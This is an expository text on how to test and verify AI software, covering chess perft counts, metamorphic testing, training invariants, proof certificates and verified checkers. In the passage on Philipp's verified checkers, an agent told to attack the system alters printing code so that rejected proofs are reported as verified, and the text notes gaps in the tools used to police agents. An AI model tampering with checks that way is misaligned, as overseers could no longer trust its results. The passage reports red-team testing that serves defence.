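Parts of an AI program may have an exact oracle even when the whole program does not. Every chess engine contains a move generator, which lists the legal moves in a position, and the correct list follows from the rules of chess. Programmers test the generator by using it to count sequences of legal moves. From the starting position, the correct counts are 20 sequences of one half-move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four. A generator that lets players expose their own king to capture produces the correct count for the first three lengths but too high a count for the fourth.

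A wrong count also helps locate the mistake. The programmer prints the count separately for each of the 20 first moves, compares these numbers with a trusted engine's, plays the move whose count differs, and repeats from there. After a few rounds, this narrows the mistake to one wrong move in one position.

A move generator that lacks castling, en passant and promotion still passes all four tests, because White needs at least three moves to clear the way for castling, a pawn cannot capture en passant before the fifth half-move, and promotion takes longer still. Programmers therefore also count from positions where such moves are immediately available. Even then, two mistakes can cancel out if one adds a move and the other omits one. These counts also do not test the search or the evaluation, where most of the defects described earlier occurred.

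### Two programs on one input

Differential testing runs two implementations of the same task on the same input and compares the results. Alpha-beta pruning should never change the value of the chosen move, so a programmer can write a slow search without pruning and compare the two on thousands of positions at a small depth. The comparison would catch a mix-up between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" in the code that chooses the move, provided it compares the moves as well as the scores. A transposition table can legitimately change the value by supplying a stored result from a deeper search, so the programmer has to switch the table off, and the test then does not cover it.

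For gradients the second implementation is very simple. A tester moves one weight w slightly up and slightly down, and measures how much the loss L changes:

[L(w + ε) − L(w − ε)] / 2ε

For a loss of ½w² at w = 3, with ε = 0.01, this gives (4.53005 − 4.47005) / 0.02 = 3, which is the correct gradient. The check needs two evaluations of the loss for each weight, so testers use it on small examples. Because it only compares the gradient with the loss, it would pass a program that computed the wrong loss but differentiated it correctly.

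Comparing a slow chess search with a fast one likewise misses any mistake they share, such as an evaluation function that undervalues bishops. For neural networks, the comparison also needs a tolerance of the kind that TTrace measures.

### Relations between unknown answers

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for either of two inputs may still know how the two answers must be related. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an addition program, which must return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a). Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and checking it requires only one program, run twice.

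One relation can expose a defect that another misses. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the distance between two numbers. If x is greater than y, it correctly returns x − y. Otherwise it returns y − x + 1, where the 1 is a mistake. Swapping the inputs should not change the result, but the function returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so this relation exposes the mistake. Adding the same amount to both inputs should not change the result either, but the function returns 2 for both (2, 3) and (5, 6), so this relation misses the mistake.

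Ba and colleagues' explanation is that swapping sends one input through the faulty line and the other around it, while adding a constant sends both along the same path. They tested this on five metamorphic methods for databases, compilers and constraint solvers. For 50 of 64 bugs, the repair overlapped with code that only one of the two inputs had run. When they used such differences in executed code to guide the choice of test inputs for databases, they found 41 per cent more bugs than with ordinary code coverage. But neither relation in the example would detect a function that doubled every distance, and even swapping fails to expose the mistake when the two numbers are equal.

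Chess programmers test a program's evaluation of positions with a relation based on symmetry. If one turns the board around and exchanges the colours, the side to move has the same prospects, so the evaluation should stay the same from that side's point of view. This test catches a bonus that someone entered for White and forgot for Black, but it misses a typo that undervalues bishops, because the typo affects both sides equally.

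A tester can check a route-finder with detours. The shortest route from S to the goal can't be longer than the shortest route from S to B plus the shortest route from B to the goal. The faulty program that overestimated the distance from B returned a route of length 4. If the tester asks it for the two legs separately and gets lengths of 2 and 1, the total of 3 proves that the first answer was wrong. A detour through A would have a length of 1 + 3 = 4 and wouldn't expose the error, so the tester has to try many intermediate places. Even then, a program that made every route twice as long as necessary would pass every check.

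*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the detour relation to learned planners that steer a simulated household robot. In one test, the robot took 367 steps to find the toilet, but only 113 when the testers added an intermediate goal. Under other relations, a stricter task, such as picking up a pillow instead of just finding it, should not take fewer steps, and changing the furniture from wood to metal should not shorten the route. On average, the four planners violated a relation in 31.9 per cent of tests.

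Each violation proves that the original plan was longer than necessary, since the shorter plan also completes the original task. It does not prove there is a coding mistake, because these planners do not guarantee shortest plans. The same violation in a route-finder with an admissible heuristic would prove a defect.

Testers can also choose a relation that is wrong. In one project that Mazouni and colleagues reviewed, testers altered the weather in road pictures and assumed that a driving network's output should stay the same. This is reasonable for steering around a bend, but a good driver slows down in rain, and other testers have required driving networks to do so. A metamorphic relation is a partial specification, and a mistake in it leads to false alarms or missed defects.

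### Failures that a learned policy could have avoided

A policy is a function that chooses an action in each state, such as a neural network that drives a car in a simulator. A crash is easy to see, but it does not show that the policy made a mistake, because the traffic may have made the crash unavoidable. To check this directly, the tester would need to know what the best possible policy would do, which is generally too hard to compute.

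Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoid this by making the task easier. Suppose state s is a stretch of busy highway and state t is the same stretch with one car removed. Decisions that get the policy through s should also get it through t. If the policy gets through s but crashes in t, it could have avoided the crash by repeating the decisions it made in s.

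Their proof is short. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If π fails more often in the easier state, then

F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t)

The tester observed that π fails more often from t than from s. The best policy fails from s no more often than π does, and it fails from t no more often than from s, because t is easier. So π fails from t more often than necessary. If π crashes in 2 per cent of runs from s and 5 per cent from t, at least three of those five percentage points were avoidable.

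Estimating such probabilities takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues therefore also used a test that needs fewer runs and fixes the random events, so that the other cars behave identically in both runs. If the policy then succeeds in s and fails in t, some policy would have succeeded in t under those events. Such a failure is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a decision that turned out badly under one set of events may be the best choice on average. Even so, most of the states they found this way were genuine bugs. In three simulated games, they found thousands of distinct failures in well-trained policies.

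The tester has to make the task easier in small steps. A policy that handles ten cars will almost certainly handle an empty road, so removing all ten at once would rarely expose a defect. The method also does not help with a policy that crashes in both the harder and the easier state, because there is no success to compare with the failure.

*Gimitest* (2026) tried the idea on Cart Pole, in which a policy moves a cart to balance a pole. It started the pole closer to vertical to make the task easier, and found more than 100 cases in which the policy failed from the new start after succeeding from the original one. Starting closer to vertical doesn't always make the task easier, because a pole that is swinging fast may be easier to balance if it starts out leaning against the direction of its swing. But Cart Pole normally has no random events after the start, so to count a failure as a defect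 in the policy, the tester needs to know only that some policy could have kept the pole up from that start. This is safe to assume when the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly.

Someone still has to decide what counts as easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated this for classical planning, where a formal model describes every action. Their program works out when one state is at least as good as another and keeps track of the best plan found so far from each state it meets. For instance, if a 12-step plan exists from state s, and state t is at least as good as s, a policy that needs 15 steps from t has done worse than it could have. These oracles found bugs much faster than methods that search for a better plan directly, and combining the two worked best. The automation depends on the formal model, which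 a driving simulator does not usually provide.

### Fuzzing deep learning libraries

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It finds unusual inputs but leaves open how to judge the outputs, and most fuzzing programs look only for crashes. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, inspected 1,068 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. They found that 63.9 per cent could detect a bug only if it caused a crash, and that only 18.9 per cent checked whether the library being tested worked correctly.

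Language models can supply some of the missing checks. Qian and colleagues had three models propose metamorphic relations for ten of these test programs. Of the 3,475 proposals, 77.3 per cent were applicable, and people had to discard the rest. The models then wrote new test programs, only about half of which were valid. The valid ones ran 18.7 per cent more of the code's branches than the originals and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes. The crash total does not measure the number of library bugs, because one bug can cause several crashes and a mistaken relation can make a correct program crash.

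Deep learning libraries need many oracles. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides silent library bugs into nine types, such as wrong outputs, faulty saving and reloading, and loss of speed. Only wrong gradients have a general oracle, the numerical check described above. Comparing results from an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor catches only numerical differences.

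The tool TransFuzz starts from old bug reports. A language model extracts from each report which function was faulty, what triggered the fault, and how to detect it. The tool then looks for functions that do a similar job, and the language model writes a test for each, including a check suited to that function. After the test runs, the model judges whether the result shows a real bug. For example, one old report concerned PyTorch functions that unexpectedly changed a global setting, such as whether the program computes gradients. TransFuzz checked for the same fault in another function that manages such settings.

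In PyTorch, TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes that nobody had reported. Of the silent bugs, 74 per cent had been in the library for more than three years, and a comparison of CPU and GPU results would have missed 96 per cent. These figures are good evidence that the older fuzzers were checking for the wrong signs. But when the researchers applied the patterns from PyTorch to two other libraries, TensorFlow and MindSpore, they found 23 crashes and no silent bugs. Because the method relies on past bug reports, it is also unlikely to find a kind of mistake that nobody has reported, and the language model may misclassify a real bug as intended behaviour.

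### Rules that should hold during training

Some defects appear only in a full training run, with its particular data, settings and number of processors. Testers can look for these by checking invariants, which are conditions that should hold at every step. BLOOM's developers would have noticed at once that copies of their normalisation layers were drifting apart if a program had checked that the copies stayed identical. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand and know which weights it applied to.

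Jiang and colleagues, who collected the 88 silent errors described earlier, built a tool called TrainCheck that infers such rules from training programs that run correctly. These runs can be small, with at most 4 GPUs and 100 steps. TrainCheck records library calls and changes in the model and optimizer, then fills in templates such as "these two values are equal", "this call always includes that change", and "these calls happen in this order". One resulting rule is that the optimizer's step must change the model's weights.

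Many rules hold only under certain conditions, so TrainCheck sorts the recorded examples into those that obey a rule and those that break it, and looks for a property that separates the two groups. If it finds none, it discards the rule. Only one example in 39 obeyed the rule that would have caught BLOOM's defect, because most weights were split across GPUs and therefore differed. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for weights that the software had not marked as split, and kept it with that condition.

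The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors to test the tool. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the defect taking effect. Programs that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size detected 2, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. In the reproduction of BLOOM's error, gradient clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. Detection took ten days in the original run.

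TrainCheck also uncovered six new bugs, all behind problems that users had already reported without knowing the cause. In one case, the optimizer's list of weights no longer matched the model after a distributed-training tool had rearranged it, a mistake described earlier. TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, 52 of which pointed to the real problem. The rest were false alarms, such as 26 reports that the program never called a function that its type of model does not use.

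Across 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2 per cent when it had learned from five or six similar programs. It caught 82 to 91 per cent of the errors that it was able to detect when it had learned from two closely related programs, and 76 per cent when it had learned from five tutorials picked at random. If the programs it learns from contain a defect, TrainCheck may learn a rule that treats the faulty behaviour as correct.

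TrainCheck missed two errors, both in parts of the program that it does not monitor. One program stopped training too early because it miscalculated the number of steps, which is an ordinary number that TrainCheck does not record. The other trained correctly but saved a corrupted copy of the model. TrainCheck also cannot follow code that a compiler has rewritten for speed, or routines in languages other than Python. To save time, it stores a short fingerprint of each array, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether their values are sensible.

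A developer who is still writing a new model has no correct training run to learn from. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool for this stage that runs 18 handwritten checks on a model and a single batch of data, usually in about a second. The tool checks, for example, that every weight receives a gradient, that the optimizer has the right list of weights, and that an untrained classifier with C classes starts with a loss near ln C (about 2.3 for ten classes).

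One of its checks is a metamorphic relation. The tool replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second, and the outputs for the other images should stay the same. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The model divides each image into windows and gives every window some information about the whole image. For two images with two windows each, the windows came from images 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the whole-image information in the order 1, 2, 1, 2. Predictions for one image therefore depended on which other images were in the batch, which the loss and accuracy curves could not have shown.

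To test the tool, Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models not used in its development. The tool detected 78 per cent of the bugs. Checking that a model can memorise a single batch, a commonly recommended test, detected only 22 per cent, because many of the bugs do not stop the loss from falling. The tool also flagged 11 of the 191 models before any bug was inserted, but several of these alarms were justified. For instance, three language models ignored the mask that marks padding tokens.

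The results on real bugs are much less encouraging. The tool examines only the model and one batch, so it could not have detected 15 of 18 silent errors from TrainCheck's public collection. Those 15 were in transfers between GPUs, distributed training, compilers, data loading and the training loop. Gwardys reproduced two of the other three, and the tool flagged both. It also could not have detected six of nine silent bugs from Stack Overflow, including one in a program that shuffled its inputs and labels separately. The 78 per cent figure therefore applies to the kinds of bug he chose to insert, nearly all of them in or close to the model, and not to the silent bugs developers are likely to have.

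Neither tool would be likely to detect the averaging error in gradient accumulation, because the calls come in the right order, every weight receives a gradient, and the arrays have the right shapes. A metamorphic test could catch it, because regrouping the same texts into different small batches should not change the average loss. In the earlier example, the faulty code gave 3.0 for batches of 10 and 90 tokens, but it gives 2.2 if the tester regroups the same tokens into two batches of 50. The tester can tell from the mismatch that the code is wrong without knowing which number is right, but first has to think of regrouping the batches.

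## Answers that come with a checkable proof

Comparing a route with a detour can show that the route is too long, but no number of passed tests can prove that it is the shortest. A certifying algorithm is a program that supplies such a proof by issuing evidence, called a certificate, along with its answer. A separate program, the checker, reads the problem, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it right. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 article by McConnell and colleagues as the seminal work on the idea.

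Checking an answer is often far simpler than finding it. Few people can find the factors of 8,051 in their heads, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker needs no search strategy, because it only has to confirm that each step in the certificate follows from earlier ones. The checker can therefore be short enough to examine closely, however complicated the solver is. A sound checker never accepts a false claim, so if a defect leads the solver to a wrong answer, the checker rejects the certificate. It may also reject a right answer because the certificate is faulty, but this doesn't lead anyone to accept a wrong answer.

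### Positive and negative answers

A plan needs no separate proof because it can be checked directly. Plan validators such as VAL start from the initial state, apply the actions in order, and check that each one is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal. A SAT solver's solution can also be checked directly. The solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and if it finds them, anyone can check them by substituting them into the conditions.

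The negative answers "no plan exists" and "no plan costs less" cannot be checked by replaying a plan. A solver that mistakenly skipped half of the possibilities prints "unsatisfiable", just like one that correctly ruled them all out. People rely on this answer in serious matters such as security analysis, where it can mean that no attack is possible, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) notes.

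Evidence for a negative answer can also be very long. For most kinds of planning, a certificate that a task is unsolvable, or that a plan is optimal, grows exponentially with the size of the task in the worst case, according to Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. This holds unless two classes of problem that nearly all computer scientists believe to be different are the same. But well-designed certificates are short for many tasks.

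### A proof in two steps

Philipp illustrates such a certificate with four conditions, or clauses, on two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause excludes one of the four combinations of values, so no combination satisfies them all. With two variables a checker could try every combination, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90. The certificate instead adds new clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones, until it reaches the empty clause, which no combination can satisfy. Each new clause comes with a hint listing the earlier clauses to use, in order.

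| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. So the clauses contradict each other. |

Proofs in the LRAT format include hints that list which clauses the checker should use. If the clauses in a hint don't lead to a contradiction, the checker rejects the proof. An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so its checkers have to search for the useful clauses. Because an LRAT checker doesn't have to search, it can be simple enough for people to prove correct. The annual SAT competition has required solvers to log proofs for years.

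### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Dold and colleagues worked out how A*, the search method behind the route-finder described earlier, can produce a certificate that its plan is optimal. A plan validator confirms that the plan works and has the stated cost, so the certificate only has to prove that no plan costs less.

The certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a cost of reaching it. This set is an invariant, because no sequence of actions that stays below the cost K can lead out of it. The checker verifies three statements about the set:

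- **Initial state lemma.** The set contains the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma.** If the set contains a state at some cost, and an action leads from there to another state, the set also contains the new state at the old cost plus the cost of the action.
- **Goal lemma.** The set contains no goal state at a cost below K.

Every plan starts inside the set and stays inside it, so no plan can reach the goal for less than K.

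On the small map used earlier, the shortest route from S to the goal runs through B and has a distance of 3. A suitable set pairs S with every distance of 0 or more, A with 1 or more, B with 2 or more, and the goal with 3 or more. The road from S to A adds 1, the road from S to B adds 2, and both roads to the goal bring the total to at least 3, so all three lemmas hold.

The faulty program, in which someone had typed 3 instead of 1 as the estimate for B, returned the route through A, which implied that no route costs less than 4. Any set that satisfies the first two lemmas must contain S at 0, so it must also contain B at 2 and then the goal at 3, which breaks the goal lemma. No valid certificate for the claim exists, so a sound checker would reject any certificate the program wrote, even if nobody knew about the cheaper route.

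A* builds the set as it searches. Whenever it takes a state from its list, it logs a line that adds the state to the set at its current cost and all higher costs. When it discards a route because it had already reached the same state at the same or lower cost, it logs that comparison. For each state still on the list at the end because its g + h is at least K, the heuristic must supply a proof that its estimate is not too high. In the correct run, A remains on the list with 1 + 3 = 4, so the proof must show that the remaining cost from A to the goal is at least 3. Since K is known only when A* finishes, the log uses placeholders for the costs, which A* fills in afterwards.

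The proof consists of inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. For example, if c₂, c₁ and c₀ are the binary digits of a cost, then 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 3 means the cost is at least 3. A proof in this form can add costs directly, and the existing checker VeriPB can read it. VeriPB has a formally verified backend, CakePB, which Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*.

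Dold and colleagues gave the details for two heuristics. One of them, the pattern database, ignores some of the task's variables, solves the simplified task exactly and stores the resulting distances. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* has since formalized their argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The formal proof shows that the certificates are sound and that a finished A* run yields a valid one. AI models did most of this work, and the later parts needed little human guidance.

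### What certificates cost

Dold and colleagues argue that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, but they ran no experiments. The slowdown has been measured in solvers for other optimisation problems. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), logging added 10.7 per cent to the median solving time and at least doubled the time for a tenth of the problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tested a solver for MaxSAT, a relative of SAT where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. The median slowdown was 19 per cent, and a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long.

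Checking took much longer than logging. The median checking time was about 6 times the solving time in the hitting-set experiments and 43 times in the branch-and-bound ones, which the researchers considered too slow for practical use. VeriPB is a simple program, but it has to work through everything the solver logged.

*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) settled one case of a mathematical question about families of sets. Producing certificates roughly doubled the computing time, from about 5 hours to 11½ hours, but checking all 14 gigabytes of them took only 33 minutes.

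Checkable proofs have already exposed wrong answers from respected software that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In the hitting-set experiments, the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly claimed nine times, on four problems, that a solution was optimal. Exact SCIP, a solver designed to avoid rounding errors, made four wrong claims.

### Errors made before the search begins

A certificate applies to the problem the solver received, which may not be the problem the user wrote. Users often state general rules, such as "every pigeon sits in a hole" and "no hole holds two pigeons". A program called a grounder turns each rule into separate conditions for each pigeon and hole. Suppose there are two pigeons and two holes, and a defect in the grounder leaves out the second hole. The solver then reports that there is no solution and issues a valid proof for the problem it received, even though the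 user's problem has a solution.

Van Caudenberg and colleagues built a grounder that logs every rewriting step and a checker that replays the steps and compares the result with the grounder's output. On 515 test problems, logging added very little time, but checking usually took two to three times as long as grounding. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 problems the grounder completed. The method covers only a restricted form of logic so far, and nobody has yet formally verified the checker.

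The set-theory result has a similar gap. The researchers split the problem into parts and certified the solver's answer to each part, but they did not certify the split itself, which rests on two theorems they proved by hand.

Wang and Abdulaziz handled the translation differently, by proving the translating program correct once and for all. They work on temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. In one of their test domains, the task is to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, with one free hand. Their program translates such a task into a network of simple machines with clocks. An unverified program then searches the network for a way to reach the goal. If it finds none, it produces a certificate, which a verified checker examines.

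The translation must match every valid plan to some run of the machines, so that if no run reaches the goal, no plan does either. Not every run has to match a valid plan. The translation tests some numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action, so it may allow runs that no real plan could follow. At worst, the system then fails to prove that an unsolvable task is unsolvable.

This reliability took 43,000 lines of Isabelle, about half of them written by hand. The system proved 75 of 397 test tasks unsolvable and ran out of time or memory on most of the others. The best unverified tool in the comparison proved 146 unsolvable, and another proved 66. The system still relies on an unverified grounder.

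### Who checks the checker?

A defect in a checker is worse than one in a solver, because no later step catches a false claim that the checker accepts. In November 2026 Philipp described an attempt to remove as much of this risk as possible while having AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write every specification, proof and line of code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs.

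For most certificate formats, the agents produced two checkers. They first wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that whenever a checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from the definitions in this specification. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that proves that Rust code meets its specification. The system blocked changes to a specification after its review so that an agent could not make its task easier by weakening what it had to prove.

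Verus, which was used to verify the fast checkers, relies on the solver z3. It turns code and its specification into logical queries, and accepts the code if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each, meaning that no input can break the specification. The fast checkers therefore depended on a solver of the kind they were supposed to check. The agents modified z3 to issue certificates that could be checked separately. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, 3,710 of them in both the reference checker and the fast one, and the other 16 in a separate checker for bit-level arithmetic. This removed the circularity because the reference checker does not depend on Verus or z3. Certifying the queries took about as long as verifying the packages in the first place.

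Philipp acknowledges that the perfect score does not show how well the method would work on other people's programs. Three of the 20 packages were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples written by him or his agents.

Philipp also found soundness defects in three proof checkers by comparing existing tools with the verified checkers and other references. One of them, drat-trim, misreads numbers with a leading zero. Suppose a problem requires only that variable 8 be true and variable 10 be false, so it has a solution. If the file writes 10 as 010, drat-trim reads the number in base 8, as some programming languages do, and gets 8. Variable 8 must then be both true and false, so drat-trim accepts a one-line proof that the problem has no solution. A companion program, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause without any hints, as if step 6 in the earlier example needed no justification.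 The third checker, lrat-trim, misused a clause that is always true.

Philipp also found defects in five solvers. z3 reported that no set contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when combined with itself, although {0, 1, 2, 3} does. clasp reported an optimal solution when a better one existed. Boolector and Bitwuzla handled the scope of certain definitions incorrectly. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced valid proofs for problems other than the ones it was given. The verified checker correctly accepted one of these proofs, since each step followed from the last. A checker therefore has to work from the original problem, not the solver's version of it. None of these defects affected the 3,726 queries, and clasp's developers fixed theirs within three days of hearing from Philipp.

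Philipp's list of what one still has to trust includes Isabelle's small core, several compilers, the part of Verus that interprets Rust, the programs that read input files, and the code that prints the verdict. An agent instructed to attack the system changed the printing code so that, under a certain setting, it reported a rejected proof as verified, even though the proved part of the checker was working correctly. Across all the attack tests, the checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools for policing the agents had six gaps, which Philipp then closed.

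The specifications also remain on the list, because no tool can establish that a specification expresses what people meant. The one for SAT proofs requires only that accepted proofs be valid, so a checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs would still meet it. Reviews by independent agents found serious mistakes. Before the agents settled one specification, four of six reviews failed, and in one a reviewer produced a false proof that the system certified. The system's own tests had reported full success each time. But nearly all the agents ran the same model, so a reviewer could share a misunderstanding with the agent whose work it reviewed. The human review was the only safeguard against a mistake they all shared, and it depended on one person reading formal definitions carefully.

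### How far people have checked solved games

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They had calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached these positions.

A complete certificate for this claim would contain a strategy by which Black never loses and another by which White never loses. Checking each strategy would mean following its single recommended move on its own turns and trying every legal reply. The team did not store such a certificate because it would have taken up tens of terabytes. They kept only the top of the search tree, about ten million positions. Anyone who wants to follow a line further has to run the solver again, so checking the stored proof requires either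 the team's program or a new one that does the same work.

The team argued that any error would almost certainly not change the result, much as Regan did about hash collisions in chess. In both cases, this argument is less convincing for coding mistakes than for isolated accidents such as a damaged disk. The team included Kishimoto and Müller, who had solved the graph history interaction problem for proofs, so it had dealt with the best-known coding mistake of that kind. The result is very probably right, but the evidence for it falls short of what the SAT competition requires for far smaller claims.

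### Where learned systems can use certificates

Most learned systems cannot issue certificates because their outputs are not exact claims. If a network labels a picture "cat", a checker has no specification to judge the label by. A certificate could prove that a network with certain weights outputs "cat" for certain pixels. That would expose a faulty chip or a wrong rounding step, but not a network trained on scrambled labels. A checker also has no specification to judge a chess engine's move by if the engine recommends it because its learned evaluation is half a pawn higher. But if the engine reports a forced mate, a checker can go through every reply.

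A learned system can use certificates when a checker can decide whether its proposed answer is correct. It then doesn't matter how the network arrived at the answer. For example, a language model that writes plans can be unreliable as long as a validator replays each plan before anyone uses it.

It is again hard to prove that no lower-cost solution exists. A neural network that estimates the remaining cost provides no proof that its estimates are not too high, and even one that was right on every training example may overestimate on the next task. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write the heuristic as an ordinary program, together with a proof that it is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. The proof assistant Lean then checks the proof.

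The model has to prove two things, namely that the estimate is 0 at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action costs. Along any plan, the estimate must then fall to 0 in steps no larger than the costs, so the plan costs at least as much as the first estimate. For a lift that carries passengers, the model's heuristic was

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number riding, and F the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, while a riding passenger only has to leave. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. That is exactly right, since the lift has to move, let the passenger board, move again and let the passenger out.

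A separate program rejects any submission from the model that adds an axiom or uses a command that skips part of a proof, and then has Lean check everything again. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted heuristic for all 13 kinds of planning task in the experiment. With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 tasks from a planning competition and 67 tasks of new kinds. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221 and 51. The guarantee covers the plans the planner finds, but not its reports that a task has no solution.

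The proofs sometimes need assumptions, for example that no two blocks rest directly on the same block, and the planner tests these before it starts a task. One test exposed a mistake in the competition's files, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

Similar arrangements are spreading to practical optimisation. *RPX* (2026) checks certificates for mathematical models that AI agents have reformulated, for instance to make a scheduling problem easier to solve. The certificate relates the new model only to the old one, so somebody still has to read the old model alongside the customer's plain-language request to check that they match.

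## Proving training and serving code correct

A certificate covers one answer, but people can prove that some of the code that trains and runs a learned system computes the right result for every permitted input. Such a proof does not cover what the model learns. For example, a program that calculates gradients correctly will still learn nothing useful from scrambled labels.

### The parts of a machine-checked proof

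Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give a small example. Some neural networks use the function log(1 + e^x), called softplus, and the training program needs its derivative. Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + e^x). The specification is that for every real number x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus. When the programmer tries to prove this in the proof assistant Lean, Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the claim to

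1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

The two sides are equal only at x = 0, so the proof fails. The programmer should have written the formula on the right-hand side. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake because both formulas give ½ there, but at x = 2 they give 0.12 and 0.88.

The proof also needs a model of the programming language, a mathematical account of what each operation does. Here the model treats division and the exponential as exact operations on real numbers. The finished proof is a list of small steps, and a short core program checks each one. Everything else that must be right for the result to hold is called the trusted base. It consists of the core program, the model of the language, the compiler, the processor and the specification.

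### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training neural networks whose calculations include random choices. Each gradient that such a program computes is noisy. The gradients are unbiased if their average over all the random choices, written E, equals the true gradient of the average loss:

E[computed gradient] = ∇ E[loss]

A bias is hard to find by testing because any single gradient may look wrong by chance. Selsam and colleagues proved that the equation holds for every network built from Certigrad's operations, provided the network meets certain conditions.

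They began with a placeholder that always returned zero, and used the unfinished proof to work out what the program had to return instead. After proving a slow version correct, they wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results and set out to prove it equivalent. The new code was short and simple, but while working on the proof they found two mistakes in it, one conceptual and one syntactic. They also found gaps in the specification. The equation holds only if, for example, each node in the network has its own identifier and certain functions are differentiable whatever the random choices are.

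The proof concerns real numbers with unlimited precision, while the running program uses floating point. Selsam and colleagues conceded that this technically invalidates the specification, but regarded rounding as a separate and well-understood kind of error. For speed, they also replaced the matrix operations they had reasoned about with an unverified library called Eigen. And they assumed the standard facts of calculus as axioms, which is riskier than it sounds, since one false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. The rule x/x = 1 looks harmless, but without the condition that x is not 0 it gives

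0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

Certigrad's first draft left out some conditions of this kind. Including them added two requirements to the theorem but did not change the code.

Certigrad trained a small image model about as well as TensorFlow did, but took 7 per cent longer per epoch on two processor cores. Its main theorem covers the gradient but not the optimizer that uses it. A program that used Certigrad's gradients but did not reset their running total between steps would swing about as badly as the earlier example, without contradicting anything Selsam and colleagues proved.

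### Checking a plan for thousands of processors

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks a narrower property of much larger models. Developers usually have a simple program that defines the model as if it ran on one device, and a complicated plan that divides the work among many GPUs. TrainVerify checks that the plan computes the same thing as the program for every input.

The tool turns each version into a graph of operations that covers a whole training step, including the gradients. It replaces the numbers with symbols that can stand for any real number. It matches the two graphs using a record of how the plan splits or copies each array, then uses the solver z3 to search for values that make their results differ.

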